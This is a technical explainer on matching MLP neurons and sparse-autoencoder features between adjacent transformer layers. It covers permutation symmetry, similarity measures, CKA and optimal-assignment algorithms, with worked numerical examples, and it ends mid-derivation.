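# Matching neurons and features between adjacent transformer MLP layers

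## What is matched, and why the layers do not line up by themselves

Matching across layers means finding which units in one layer of a transformer correspond to which units in the next. A transformer, the neural network architecture behind nearly all current language models, represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) block, which processes each token separately. The units to match are either the neurons of the MLP blocks or features that a second network extracts from the model's activations.

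All the blocks share the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum, for each token, of the initial embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Every block takes its input from this sum by a linear projection and adds its output back into it. Comparing two layers makes sense because both work on the same running vector.

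### The MLP block, neuron by neuron

Write x for the residual stream vector that reaches an MLP block. (In practice the block receives a normalised copy, but one can merge the normalisation into the neighbouring weights up to a scaling factor.) The block computes

y = Σᵢ φ(rᵢ · x + bᵢ) wᵢ + c

and the stream continues as x + y. The sum runs over the block's neurons, or hidden units, of which there are typically four times as many as x has coordinates. Neuron i has a read vector rᵢ and a bias bᵢ. The dot product rᵢ · x measures how far the stream points along the read vector, and the nonlinearity φ turns the result into the neuron's activation. A common choice of φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The neuron then contributes its write vector wᵢ, multiplied by the activation. The last term, c, is a constant.

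Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the read and write vectors "keys" and "values", and they tested whether single neurons respond to recognisable patterns. They sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for recurring patterns in these texts and found at least one for every neuron. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. It is therefore reasonable to try to match individual neurons between layers, although the average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that few represent only one thing.

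### Why the numbering carries no meaning

Take a residual stream with two coordinates and a block with two ReLU neurons and no biases. Let the input be x = (3, 1).

| | Read vector | Write vector | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 4) |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) |

The block adds (4, 4) to the stream. If we swap the two neurons, so that the one with read vector (1, 1) comes first, the activations become 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 4. The block still adds (4, 4), because only the order of the two contributions in the sum has changed. The same holds for every other input. However, each neuron's read and write vectors must stay together. Swapping only the read vectors would make the block add 4 · (0, 2) + 2 · (1, 0) = (2, 8).

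The general proof, which Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, sets out for ordinary multi-layer perceptrons, takes one line. Stack the read vectors as the rows of a matrix W_in and the write vectors as the columns of W_out, leave out the biases, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the hidden units. Since φ acts on each coordinate separately, it does not matter whether one reorders before or after applying it, and so

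W_out Pᵀ φ(P W_in x) = W_out Pᵀ P φ(W_in x) = W_out φ(W_in x).

A block with d neurons therefore has d! equivalent orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits when d is 4,096. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists gated blocks for Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. These blocks give each neuron a second read vector, but *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) notes that neurons in the common SwiGLU type can be reordered just as freely.

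Training starts from random weights, and nothing in it ties neuron 17 of one layer to neuron 17 of the next. If two layers contained exactly the same 4,096 neurons, each layer in its own random order, pairing by index would get one pair right on average, because a random permutation of any length leaves one item in place on average.

### Features, and where the autoencoder sits

Neurons are an awkward unit in one respect: many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. Researchers train it, after the model itself is finished, to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic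 Permutability*, write it as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ is again a nonlinearity, f has many more entries than x, and the training objective rewards both a close reconstruction x̂ and a sparse f. The average number of non-zero entries per token is the SAE's L0. Each entry of f is a feature. Its row of W_enc is its read vector (the encoder vector) and its column of W_dec is its write vector (the decoder vector). This is the MLP equation over again, and the order of the dictionary is just as arbitrary. Balagansky and colleagues start from exactly this point: feature i at one layer may correspond to feature j at the next, and as a baseline they kept the features in their original order and found large errors between the paired weights.

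The meaning of a match between SAE features depends on where the SAEs are placed. An SAE on the residual stream describes the running total. Each block only adds to that total, and Elhage and colleagues point out that information in it persists unless a later block actively deletes it. Matching features after layers 10 and 11 may therefore show only that some information persisted, and the layer 11 MLP may not have changed it.

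An SAE on the MLP output describes what a single block adds, so a match there means that two blocks write the same thing. This is a stronger claim, about the blocks themselves, but the SAE only approximates each block's output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an MLP-output SAE in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE accounted for about 70% of the variance in the block's output, so matching its features cannot cover the remaining 30%.

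An SAE on the MLP hidden layer describes patterns of neuron activations. Its decoder vectors have one coordinate per neuron, and the order of neurons in each layer is arbitrary, so the angle between a decoder vector from layer 10 and one from layer 11 means nothing. One can instead multiply each vector by its own block's W_out, which converts the pattern of neurons into a direction in the residual stream, or compare the tokens on which the features are active.

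A correspondence between features is a separate finding from a correspondence between neurons, and the second probably can't be inferred from the first. Ye and colleagues found that neurons and SAE features scored in a similar range on eight automatic metrics. But they also studied a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the MLP block's output from its input, and found that most of its features had no similar neuron in that block. They suspect that transcoders may partly produce new features instead of translating what the block does.

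### Similarity and coupling

Two units in neighbouring layers can be matched in two different ways. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, and neuron A in the earlier layer has read vector (1, 0, 0) and write vector (0, 1, 0).

Suppose first that the next layer contains a neuron B with the same read and write vectors as A. B then responds to the same inputs as A and adds the same output. This is similarity, and it is measured by comparing A's read vector with B's read vector and A's write vector with B's write vector. A's output does not contribute to B's activation, because the dot product of A's write vector and B's read vector is (0, 1, 0) · (1, 0, 0) = 0.

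Suppose the next layer contains a neuron C with read vector (0, 1, 0) and write vector (0, 0, 1). By the measure just used, A and C have nothing in common. But the dot product of A's write vector with C's read vector is 1, so an activation of 2 in A raises C's input by 2. The two neurons are coupled, meaning that the earlier one writes what the later one reads. Elhage and colleagues call such dot products virtual weights. Multiplying the later layer's input matrix by the earlier layer's output matrix gives the virtual weight for every pair of neurons.

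A neuron strongly coupled to one in the previous layer may erase the earlier neuron's feature rather than copy it. If C's write vector is changed to (0, −1, 0), for example, C removes from the stream what A has written there. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such neurons, whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and suggest that they clear space in a crowded stream.

Large virtual weights can also be misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, researchers at Anthropic broke a one-layer transformer into virtual weights and measured each one's effect on the model's predictions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. They attribute such weights to compression, because far more units share the stream than it has dimensions and some unrelated units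 end up connected. A one-layer model cannot show how often this happens between adjacent MLP blocks, but the same crowding occurs there, so a coupling computed from weights alone is better treated as a candidate until activations on real text confirm it.

### Two layers of one model, or two models

Most of the theory of neuron matching comes from a related problem, matching two separately trained networks. Crisostomi considers networks with the same architecture that learned the same task from different random starting points. Averaging their weights directly usually ruins performance, because permutation symmetry lets each network have its neurons in a different order. Entezari and colleagues conjecture that, for most such networks, suitably reordering the neurons makes every mixture of their weights perform about as well as the two originals. If this is true, a good match exists and the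 only difficulty is finding it.

Adjacent layers of one model are in one respect easier to compare than layers of two independently trained models: they share a residual stream, so their read and write vectors are directly comparable. The residual streams of two independently trained transformers need not agree. In theory, one could rotate the whole stream of either model, adjust every matrix that touches it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that individual coordinates do carry special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm. But neither the theory nor this finding gives a reason to expect coordinate 5 to mean the same thing in both models.

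Geva and colleagues used the model's output embeddings to translate each neuron's write vector into a prediction of the next word, then compared it with the words that followed the texts that most activated the neuron. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for random guessing. They suggest as one possible explanation that the lower layers do not work in the same space as the output. However, the test compares each layer with the end of the network. If the representation drifted slowly with depth, agreement would be low in the early layers even though adjacent layers were still comparable.

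The other difference makes matching harder within a model, because two layers of one network do different work, whereas two networks with the same task do the same work. The second layer acts on a stream that already contains the first layer's contribution, so repeating that contribution has no obvious benefit. In the annotations that Geva and colleagues collected, surface patterns such as a shared last word dominate layers 1 to 9, and patterns of topic and context become more prominent in layers 10 to 16. Some units may therefore have no true partner in the next layer, and Balagansky and colleagues found features whose best available match was poor.

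A complete one-to-one matching assigns every unit a partner, even when no good one exists. Poor matches can occur even where we would most expect true partners. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained with the same objective on activations from the same source, one of them on only a fraction of the data. Matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors can produce mostly the same pairs, while far fewer of the pairs are strongly aligned. Agreement between the two methods shows that a partner is the best available, but it may still be a poor match.

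### Two uses and what they demand

Some researchers match layers to trace where in the network a concept first appears, how long it lasts and what it turns into. For this purpose, two matched features must have the same meaning, so that a person who read the texts that activate them would describe both the same way. Small differences in their weights do not matter. But features with the same meaning may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which matches features between SAEs from different training runs, recommends reporting both how many pairs have nearly parallel decoder vectors and how many pass a test of their effect on the output.

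The other use is merging, which shrinks the model by replacing several MLP blocks with one shared block. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) gives size as a practical reason for choosing these blocks, since they hold around two-thirds of a transformer's non-embedding parameters. The shared block is an average of the originals and has to replace them, so the order of the neurons matters. For example, the two-neuron block from the table and its reordered copy compute the same function, but averaging them position by position gives both neurons the read vector (1, 0) and the write vector (0.5, 1). For x = (3, 1), the merged block adds (3, 6), where each original added (4, 4). Restoring the copy's neurons to their original order before averaging gives a merged block that computes exactly the same function as the originals.

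Lamaakal (2026), in *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression*, uses the same kind of match, but it can be less exact than in merging. He reorders each layer's hidden units to resemble those of the layer before, predicts one layer from the other and stores the difference. A poor match takes some extra storage, but the stored difference corrects the prediction, whereas merging keeps no difference to correct it with.

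Merging two neurons by averaging their weights can change the output even when both neurons compute the same function. A ReLU neuron with read vector (2, 0) and write vector (0, 1) computes the same function as one with read vector (1, 0) and write vector (0, 2), and for the input (1, 0) each adds (0, 2). Their average has read vector (1.5, 0) and write vector (0, 1.5), and adds (0, 2.25) for the same input. The two neurons are a perfect match for tracing, but they have to be rescaled to a common scale before they are merged.

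## Choosing a measure of similarity between units

Matching starts with a score for every candidate pair of units. Let unit i of the earlier layer have read vector rᵢ and write vector wᵢ, and unit j of the later layer have r′ⱼ and w′ⱼ. Two MLP blocks with 4,096 neurons each give about 17 million scores. One can compute these scores from the weights alone or from the units' activations on text, and the two methods can rank quite different pairs highest.

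### Measures computed from the weights

The most common weight-based measure is the cosine, the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The read cosine, cos(rᵢ, r′ⱼ), shows whether two units respond to the same direction in the residual stream. It leaves out the bias, so a neuron that fires on every tenth token and one that fires on every ten-thousandth can have a read cosine of 1. The write cosine, cos(wᵢ, w′ⱼ), shows whether two units add the same direction to the stream, regardless of when they fire.

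For SAE features, the write cosine is usually called the decoder cosine. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to compare a small dictionary with a larger one for the same activations. They counted a feature of the larger dictionary as new if its highest decoder cosine with any feature of the smaller one fell below a threshold. After some exploration, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B, so a cutoff that works for one model may not work for another.

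Read and write cosines can be combined by averaging:

s = ½ cos(rᵢ, r′ⱼ) + ½ cos(wᵢ, w′ⱼ)

However, an average of 0.5 is ambiguous. Both cosines may be 0.5, or the units may read from the same direction and write to unrelated ones. Using the smaller cosine instead of the average separates these cases.

A further option is the squared distance:

d = ‖rᵢ − r′ⱼ‖² + ‖wᵢ − w′ⱼ‖²

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between a and b is 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so it ranks pairs exactly as the cosine does. For other vectors it also depends on length, which makes it useful for merging. Averaging two vectors moves each of them by half their difference, and the squared distance therefore measures how far a merge would change the weights. The two ReLU neurons at the end of the last section, which compute the same function at different scales, have read and write cosines of 1 but a squared distance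 of 2. (The section on gated activations deals with such differences of scale and sign.)

The coupling score is the virtual weight from the last section. For SAE features, one obtains it for all pairs at once by multiplying the later layer's encoder matrix by the earlier layer's decoder matrix:

C = W_enc⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ W_dec⁽ˡ⁾, with entries Cⱼᵢ = r′ⱼ · wᵢ

For neurons, W_in of the later block and W_out of the earlier block replace them. Dividing an entry of C by the lengths of both vectors gives a cosine, which is easier to compare across pairs. Either way, the score covers only the direct path. The attention block between the two MLP blocks also receives unit i's output and may pass it on in another form.

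Two SAE features on the residual stream can have a high coupling score just because they are the same feature in two layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine between each feature's own encoder and decoder vectors. In SAEs for Gemma-2-9B the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones, and in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B it was well below the Gemma values. If a feature passes from one layer to the next with the same decoder vector, and its encoder and decoder in the later layer have a cosine of 0.8, then the later encoder also has a cosine of 0.8 with the earlier decoder. A high coupling score is therefore better evidence that one feature feeds into a different one if the write cosine of the pair is low.

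Some evidence suggests that scores of this type predict real effects. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on each other token. They selected features that, judging by the weights, should strongly affect a particular head. They set each feature to zero on text where it was active, and did the same with a comparison feature that had a decoder vector of similar length and was active on the same token. In nearly every layer they tested, removing the selected feature changed the head's attention more in over 90% of pairs. But these features had extreme scores, and the test concerned attention heads. It remains unknown whether a moderate coupling between two MLP neurons predicts a real effect.

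### Measures computed from activations

To compare activations, one runs the same text through the model and records aᵢ(t) and a′ⱼ(t), the activations of the two units on token t. Their Pearson correlation over n tokens is

ρᵢⱼ = Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(a′ⱼ(t) − ā′ⱼ) / (n σᵢ σ′ⱼ)

where ā is a unit's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion. It doesn't depend on the scale of either unit, and it contains no information about what the units write.

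*Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* uses this correlation to align neurons before averaging, with values recorded just before the nonlinearity. For SwiGLU blocks, the method records them after the two projections have been multiplied, since a single reordering has to suit both. Before the nonlinearity, every token contributes to the correlation, including those on which neither neuron fires, whereas after a ReLU the correlation depends mostly on when the neurons fire. Recording before the nonlinearity therefore gets more information from a small sample of text. The method needs only about 10,000 tokens, and the paper cites work in which as few as 3–5% of feed-forward activations were non-zero. At that rate, an average neuron would have only 300 to 500 non-zero values in the sample.

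SAE features are sparser still, and for them it is natural to compare the sets of tokens on which they fire. Write F for the set of tokens on which the earlier feature fires and F′ for the later one's:

- Jaccard similarity = |F ∩ F′| / |F ∪ F′|
- Sufficiency = |F ∩ F′| / |F|, the probability that the later feature fires given that the earlier one does
- Necessity = |F ∩ F′| / |F′|, the probability that the earlier feature fires given that the later one does

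Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, computed all three, and the Pearson correlation, for every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. The two conditional probabilities are useful when one feature is more specific than the other, a relation that the Jaccard similarity alone could easily miss. If the earlier feature fires on 100 tokens and the later one on 10 of those, the Jaccard similarity and the sufficiency are both only 0.1, but the necessity is 1. Balcells and colleagues found, for example, a layer 2 feature for mentions of Estonia that almost never fired without two layer 1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, particularly in Estonia.

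These measures require a definition of firing. The largest activations of different features vary so widely that a fixed cutoff would exclude some features altogether and count others as active almost all the time. Balcells and colleagues therefore counted a feature as active when it reached 20% of its own maximum. However, a single extremely high activation raises that feature's threshold on all other tokens.

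Activation measures also don't distinguish similarity from coupling. In the last section, neuron A wrote the direction that neuron C read. If A is the main source of that direction, C will fire whenever A does, so their correlation and Jaccard score will be high even though they read and write different things. We can distinguish this case from two neurons that do the same work only by comparing their weights.

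### A pair on which the measures disagree

Suppose neuron A in the earlier layer fires on names of months and neuron B in the later layer fires on words such as "page" and "chapter". Both make the model expect a number next. A has read vector (1, 0, 0) and write vector (0, 0, 1), while B has read vector (0, 1, 0) and write vector (0, 0.2, 1). Both are ReLU neurons without biases. On six tokens their values are:

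| Token | A before ReLU | A after ReLU | B before ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| July | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| page | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| chapter | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| the | −7 | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| of | −7 | 0 | −7 | 0 |

The measures give the following scores for this pair:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Write cosine | 0.98 |
| Read cosine | 0 |
| Average of the two cosines | 0.49 |
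| Squared distance | 2.04 |
| Coupling | 0 |
| Pearson correlation before ReLU | 0.79 |
| Pearson correlation after ReLU | −0.50 |
| Jaccard, sufficiency and necessity | 0 |

Neurons A and B are nearly identical by write cosine, but they never fire together. Their correlation before the ReLU is also high, but this has little to do with what either neuron does. The tokens "the" and "of" push both inputs far below zero, and they contribute 50 of the 66 units in the sum of products in the correlation's numerator.

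The right score depends on the purpose. Grouping A with B makes sense for finding where the model prepares to predict a number, but not for following the concept of a month through the layers. Merging the two neurons would be a mistake, because the averaged neuron has read vector (0.5, 0.5, 0) and its activation on "March" is only 0.5, compared with 2 for A.

### How far decoder cosine predicts activation

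For SAE features, disagreements as stark as this one seem to be less common. Leask and colleagues compared features from two SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 features, they had trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine and activation similarity had an R² of 0.87. They preferred the cosine because it takes less compute and reflects a feature's effect on the reconstruction. In one pair with a cosine of 0.99, both features fired strongly on the same inputs. By contrast, the larger SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure" whose nearest neighbours in the smaller one had cosines of only about 0.3.

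The figure of 0.87 applies to two dictionaries for the same activations, not to dictionaries for adjacent layers. Both SAEs received the same vector on every token, which made it easy for two features with the same direction to fire together. By the next layer, the attention and MLP blocks have added to the residual stream, and the model may represent a concept in a slightly different direction. Balcells and colleagues cited this possible drift as one reason to be cautious about comparing decoder directions between layers by cosine similarity. They tried the measure, found the early results unpromising and did not analyse it further. This is fairly weak evidence against the measure, and later sections describe studies that match adjacent layers by their weights and test the results.

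The figure also does not carry over to neurons. An SAE learns to reconstruct its input, so a feature is useful when it fires on vectors that contain its own decoder direction. An MLP neuron is not trained to do this, so neuron A can fire on months and output a direction that means "expect a number".

### Preparing the weights and the data

Read vectors from different layers are not directly comparable until one has accounted for the normalisation in front of each block. In models with LayerNorm, the block reads

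LN(x) = g ⊙ x̃ + β

Here x̃ is the stream vector after subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation, g is a learned gain for each coordinate, β is a learned shift, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A neuron's input is then

r · LN(x) + b = (g ⊙ r) · x̃ + (r · β + b)

and so one replaces r by g ⊙ r and b by r · β + b. This is called folding the gain into the weights, and it leaves the block's output unchanged. Since the coordinates of x̃ sum to zero, one can also subtract from each folded read vector the mean of its own coordinates. RMSNorm, a simpler variant in many recent models, does not subtract the mean and usually has no shift, which leaves only the gain to fold. If a model also normalises a block's output, the gain of that second normalisation belongs in the write vectors.

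The correction can be large. Take two neurons with read vectors (1, 1) and (1, 4), in layers whose gains are (1, 1) and (4, 1). The raw cosine is 0.86. Folding the gains into the read vectors gives (1, 1) and (4, 4), whose cosine is 1. SAE features that read the stream directly have no gain to fold, but their activation thresholds need a comparable adjustment (see the section on matching SAE features from their weights).

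Folding cannot remove the division by the standard deviation, which changes from token to token. This division scales all inputs to a block by the same factor, so it does not affect cosines, but it makes the real effect of a given coupling vary with the token. Liu and Deng faced a version of this problem because they normalised each decoder vector separately, whereas the model normalises the whole residual stream. They compared scores with and without their normalisation for 128 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B and found an average rank correlation of about 0.88 to 0.99 in each layer. The ranking of features therefore hardly depends on this choice, though the comparison does not include the normalisation that the model applies in context.

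A second distortion comes from directions that all units in a layer share. Suppose every write vector in both layers has a large first coordinate, and two of them are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.99. If the average write vector in each layer is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. Without this step, nearly all pairs look similar, and good and bad matches differ only in the second decimal place. A merge must still use the original vectors, because the shared component contributes to the block's output. Pearson correlation doesn't need this correction because it already subtracts each unit's mean activation.

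The text used to compare units should resemble the text on which the match needs to hold, since a unit for French legal terms will not fire on English news. Units that fire more rarely require more tokens. In a GPT-2 Small SAE with 24,576 features, Leask and colleagues found an L0 of about 43, so the average feature fires on 0.17% of tokens. Although 10,000 tokens suffice for aligning neurons before the nonlinearity, the average SAE feature would fire only about 17 times in that sample, and many would fire less often or never.

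Balcells and colleagues used 10 million tokens to compute their similarity scores. With 2 million, at least 96% of feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 fired together ten times or fewer, and with 10 million the share was still 86%. They warn that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious. Going from 10 to 100 million tokens changed the Pearson correlations by only 0.00019 on average. But a few thousand unstable matches would not show up in that average, because most of the roughly six billion pairs have correlations near zero at any sample size. Storing the activations for 10 million tokens would have required keeping about 3 trillion numbers, so they processed the text in small batches, kept only running counts, sums and sums of squares, and computed the scores from these at the end.

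Some units never fire on the sample. After the nonlinearity, such a dead unit has a standard deviation of zero, so its Pearson correlation is undefined. Its weights still have cosine similarities with those of other units, and these may be high by accident. For tracing, it is safest to drop dead units before matching. A merge needs a position for every neuron, so dead neurons can be set aside and paired with whatever remains after the others are matched. A unit that never fires on 10,000 tokens may just fire rarely, and could be active in a larger sample.

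### Why a score for whole layers yields no pairs

Many studies compare layers as wholes, most often by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X be a matrix with one row per token and one column per unit of the earlier layer, and let Y be the same for the later layer, each with its column means subtracted. The linear version of CKA is

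CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. One can arrive at this formula by asking whether the two layers agree about which tokens are alike. The matrix XXᵀ holds the dot product between every two tokens in the earlier layer, YYᵀ holds the same for the later layer, and CKA is the cosine between these two matrices when each is treated as one long vector, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. The score runs from 0 to 1. The two layers must process the same tokens but can have different numbers of units, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out.

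The numerator also shows why CKA cannot deliver a matching. Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product between one unit in the earlier layer and one in the later layer, summed over tokens, which is exactly the type of information that matching requires. CKA squares all the entries and adds them up, and the sum is the same wherever the large entries stand. Take two uncorrelated units x₁ and x₂ with equal variance, and consider three possible later layers:

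| Later layer | Correlations of its first unit with x₁ and x₂ | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| x₂, x₁ | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 |

The correct pairings for the first two layers are opposite. For the third, no pairing is correct, because each later unit is an equal mixture of both earlier ones. CKA is 1 in all three cases. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that is unaffected by rotations, because it is then also unaffected by reordering the units, and their order is arbitrary. They did not want it to be unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, as canonical correlation analysis, an older method, is. They proved that any measure with that property gives the same result for all layers whose activations have full rank and that have at least as many units as there are examples. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023)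 describes a whole-layer score that starts from correlations between individual neurons, and it too is unaffected by reordering.

CKA can still help decide which layers are worth matching. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers* used it to compare the outputs of all feed-forward blocks in a GPT-2 model, an image classifier and a translation model, and found groups of highly similar blocks in each. It recorded the outputs before they joined the residual stream, so the shared stream cannot account for the similarity, as it could for complete layers. Attention outputs did not show the same pattern. A high score between two blocks suggests that their neurons may match, but a pairwise measure is needed to identify which ones.

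### When features are in superposition

A low score, however, need not mean that two layers represent different things. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, analysed how superposition affects CKA and similar scores. They write a network's activations as y = Az, where z lists n features, most of them zero on any given input, and the matrix A compresses them into m neurons. Two networks a and b can encode exactly the same features z with different matrices. Assuming that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the authors derive

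CKA ≈ Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) Tr(G_b²)), with G = AᵀA

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each entry of G is the dot product between the directions that represent two features in one network. The features themselves drop out of the formula, and the score depends on how each network packs them together. If the two matrices are random and independent, the expected score is roughly m/(m + n). With 1,000 features in 100 neurons, two networks with identical features would score only about 0.09.

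The simulations closely followed these predictions, and scores from linear regression between the two networks declined similarly. Even the ranking of pairs could be wrong. Two networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than two that shared all of them, because the second pair compressed its features more heavily.

They propose recovering the features with SAEs and comparing those instead. In simulations where the true features were known, this restored much of the lost similarity. They also tested pairs of pretrained vision models, and in most cases the SAE features of one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. Some of this improvement may come from the training objective, since they trained the SAEs jointly on both models and rewarded features that could reconstruct either one.

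The analysis concerns separate networks, and independent random matrices are its worst case. The effect is probably smaller for residual stream features in adjacent layers, because a feature that persists in the stream keeps roughly the same direction. The hidden neurons of two MLP blocks have no such continuity. Each block may spread the same feature over a different set of neurons, as in the third row of the table above, where the best correlation between any two units was 0.71 although both layers carried the same information. Weak correlations between neurons can therefore mean either that the layers have nothing in common or that single neurons don't represent what they have in common. Comparing the SAE features of the two hidden layers by the tokens on which they fire helps distinguish these cases.

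## Turning similarities into pairs

A table of scores leaves open which units to pair, because several units in one layer can have the same best partner in the next. Suppose the earlier layer has units A1, A2 and A3, the later layer has units B1, B2 and B3, and their scores are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

### Four rules on the same table

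The nearest-neighbour rule matches each unit in the earlier layer to the later-layer unit with the highest score in its row. A1 and A2 both get B1, A3 gets B3, and B2 has no partner. The result depends on the direction of matching. If we start from the later layer, B1 and B2 both get A1, and A2 has no partner.

We can remove collisions by keeping a pair only when each unit is the other's nearest neighbour, which leaves A1–B1 and A3–B3. A mutual pair can still be a poor match. A3–B3 scores only 0.4 but is kept because neither unit has a higher-scoring match.

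Greedy pairing takes the highest score in the table, crosses out its row and column, and repeats. It picks A1–B1 (0.9), then A3–B3 (0.4), then A2–B2 (0.3), for a total of 1.6. Without ties, it always includes every mutual nearest-neighbour pair, since no other entry in that pair's row or column can be picked first. The other units are paired using the scores that remain, so A2 is matched with B2 at 0.3 even though it scored 0.8 with B1.

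An optimal assignment is a complete one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Here it is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 2.0. It leaves out A1–B1, the highest-scoring pair in the table, because moving A1 to B2 lowers its score by only 0.1, while moving A2 to B1 raises its score by 0.5. Greedy pairing can do worse than in this example, but with non-negative scores it always reaches at least half the optimal total, because each greedy pair blocks at most two optimal pairs, neither of which has a higher score.

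Maximising total similarity makes sense for merging, where every neuron needs a partner and a bad pair damages the merged block, but it can be wrong for tracing. If A1 and B1 are the same feature and A2 is a near-duplicate of A1, the optimal assignment breaks up the correct pair to find a partner for A2. Mutual nearest neighbours are safer in that case. Looking for pairs on which the rules agree doesn't help, since A3–B3 is the only pair that all four rules return.

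### Computing the optimal assignment

Three units allow six complete pairings, few enough to check by hand, but thousands of neurons allow far too many. The Hungarian algorithm avoids checking them all by giving each row and column a number, called a label, chosen so that the two labels for any cell add up to at least its score. The sum of all the labels is then an upper limit on the total score of any one-to-one pairing. In the example, the labels 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 work for both the rows and the columns. The six labels add up to 2.0, so no pairing can beat the one above.

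The Hungarian algorithm can start by labeling each row with its highest score and each column with zero. It pairs two units only if their labels add up to exactly their score. When it cannot place a unit, it either re-pairs units that already have partners or adjusts the labels so that new pairs qualify. For each new unit, the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm finds the chain of re-pairings that makes room for it with the highest total score. It reaches the same final total and is usually faster. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* uses the Jonker-Volgenant implementation in SciPy, a Python library.

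In the worst case, the time for either algorithm grows with the cube of the number of units, so matching 16,384 neurons can take 64 times as long as matching 4,096. Memory use grows with the square of that number. A table of 16,384 by 16,384 scores has about 268 million entries, which take up 1.07 GB as 32-bit numbers. SciPy converts them to 64 bits, which doubles the size. For two SAEs with 65,536 features each, the 32-bit table alone would need about 17 GB.

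Finding nearest neighbours is much less computationally demanding. One can compute the scores for a few hundred rows at a time, keeping only the best entry so far in each row and column. For very large dictionaries, it also helps to solve the assignment using only each unit's 50 or so best candidates, although a complete one-to-one pairing may then not exist.

### The objective for two blocks of one model

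If the aim is to average two MLP blocks, the best reordering is the one that brings their weights as close together as possible. Let W_in and W_out be the weights of the earlier block and W′_in and W′_out those of the later one, and let the permutation matrix P reorder the later block's neurons. The quantity to minimise is

‖W_in − P W′_in‖² + ‖W_out − W′_out Pᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Multiplying out the squares gives the squared size of each of the four matrices, which reordering does not change, and two cross terms. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising

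⟨W_in, P W′_in⟩ + ⟨W_out, W′_out Pᵀ⟩

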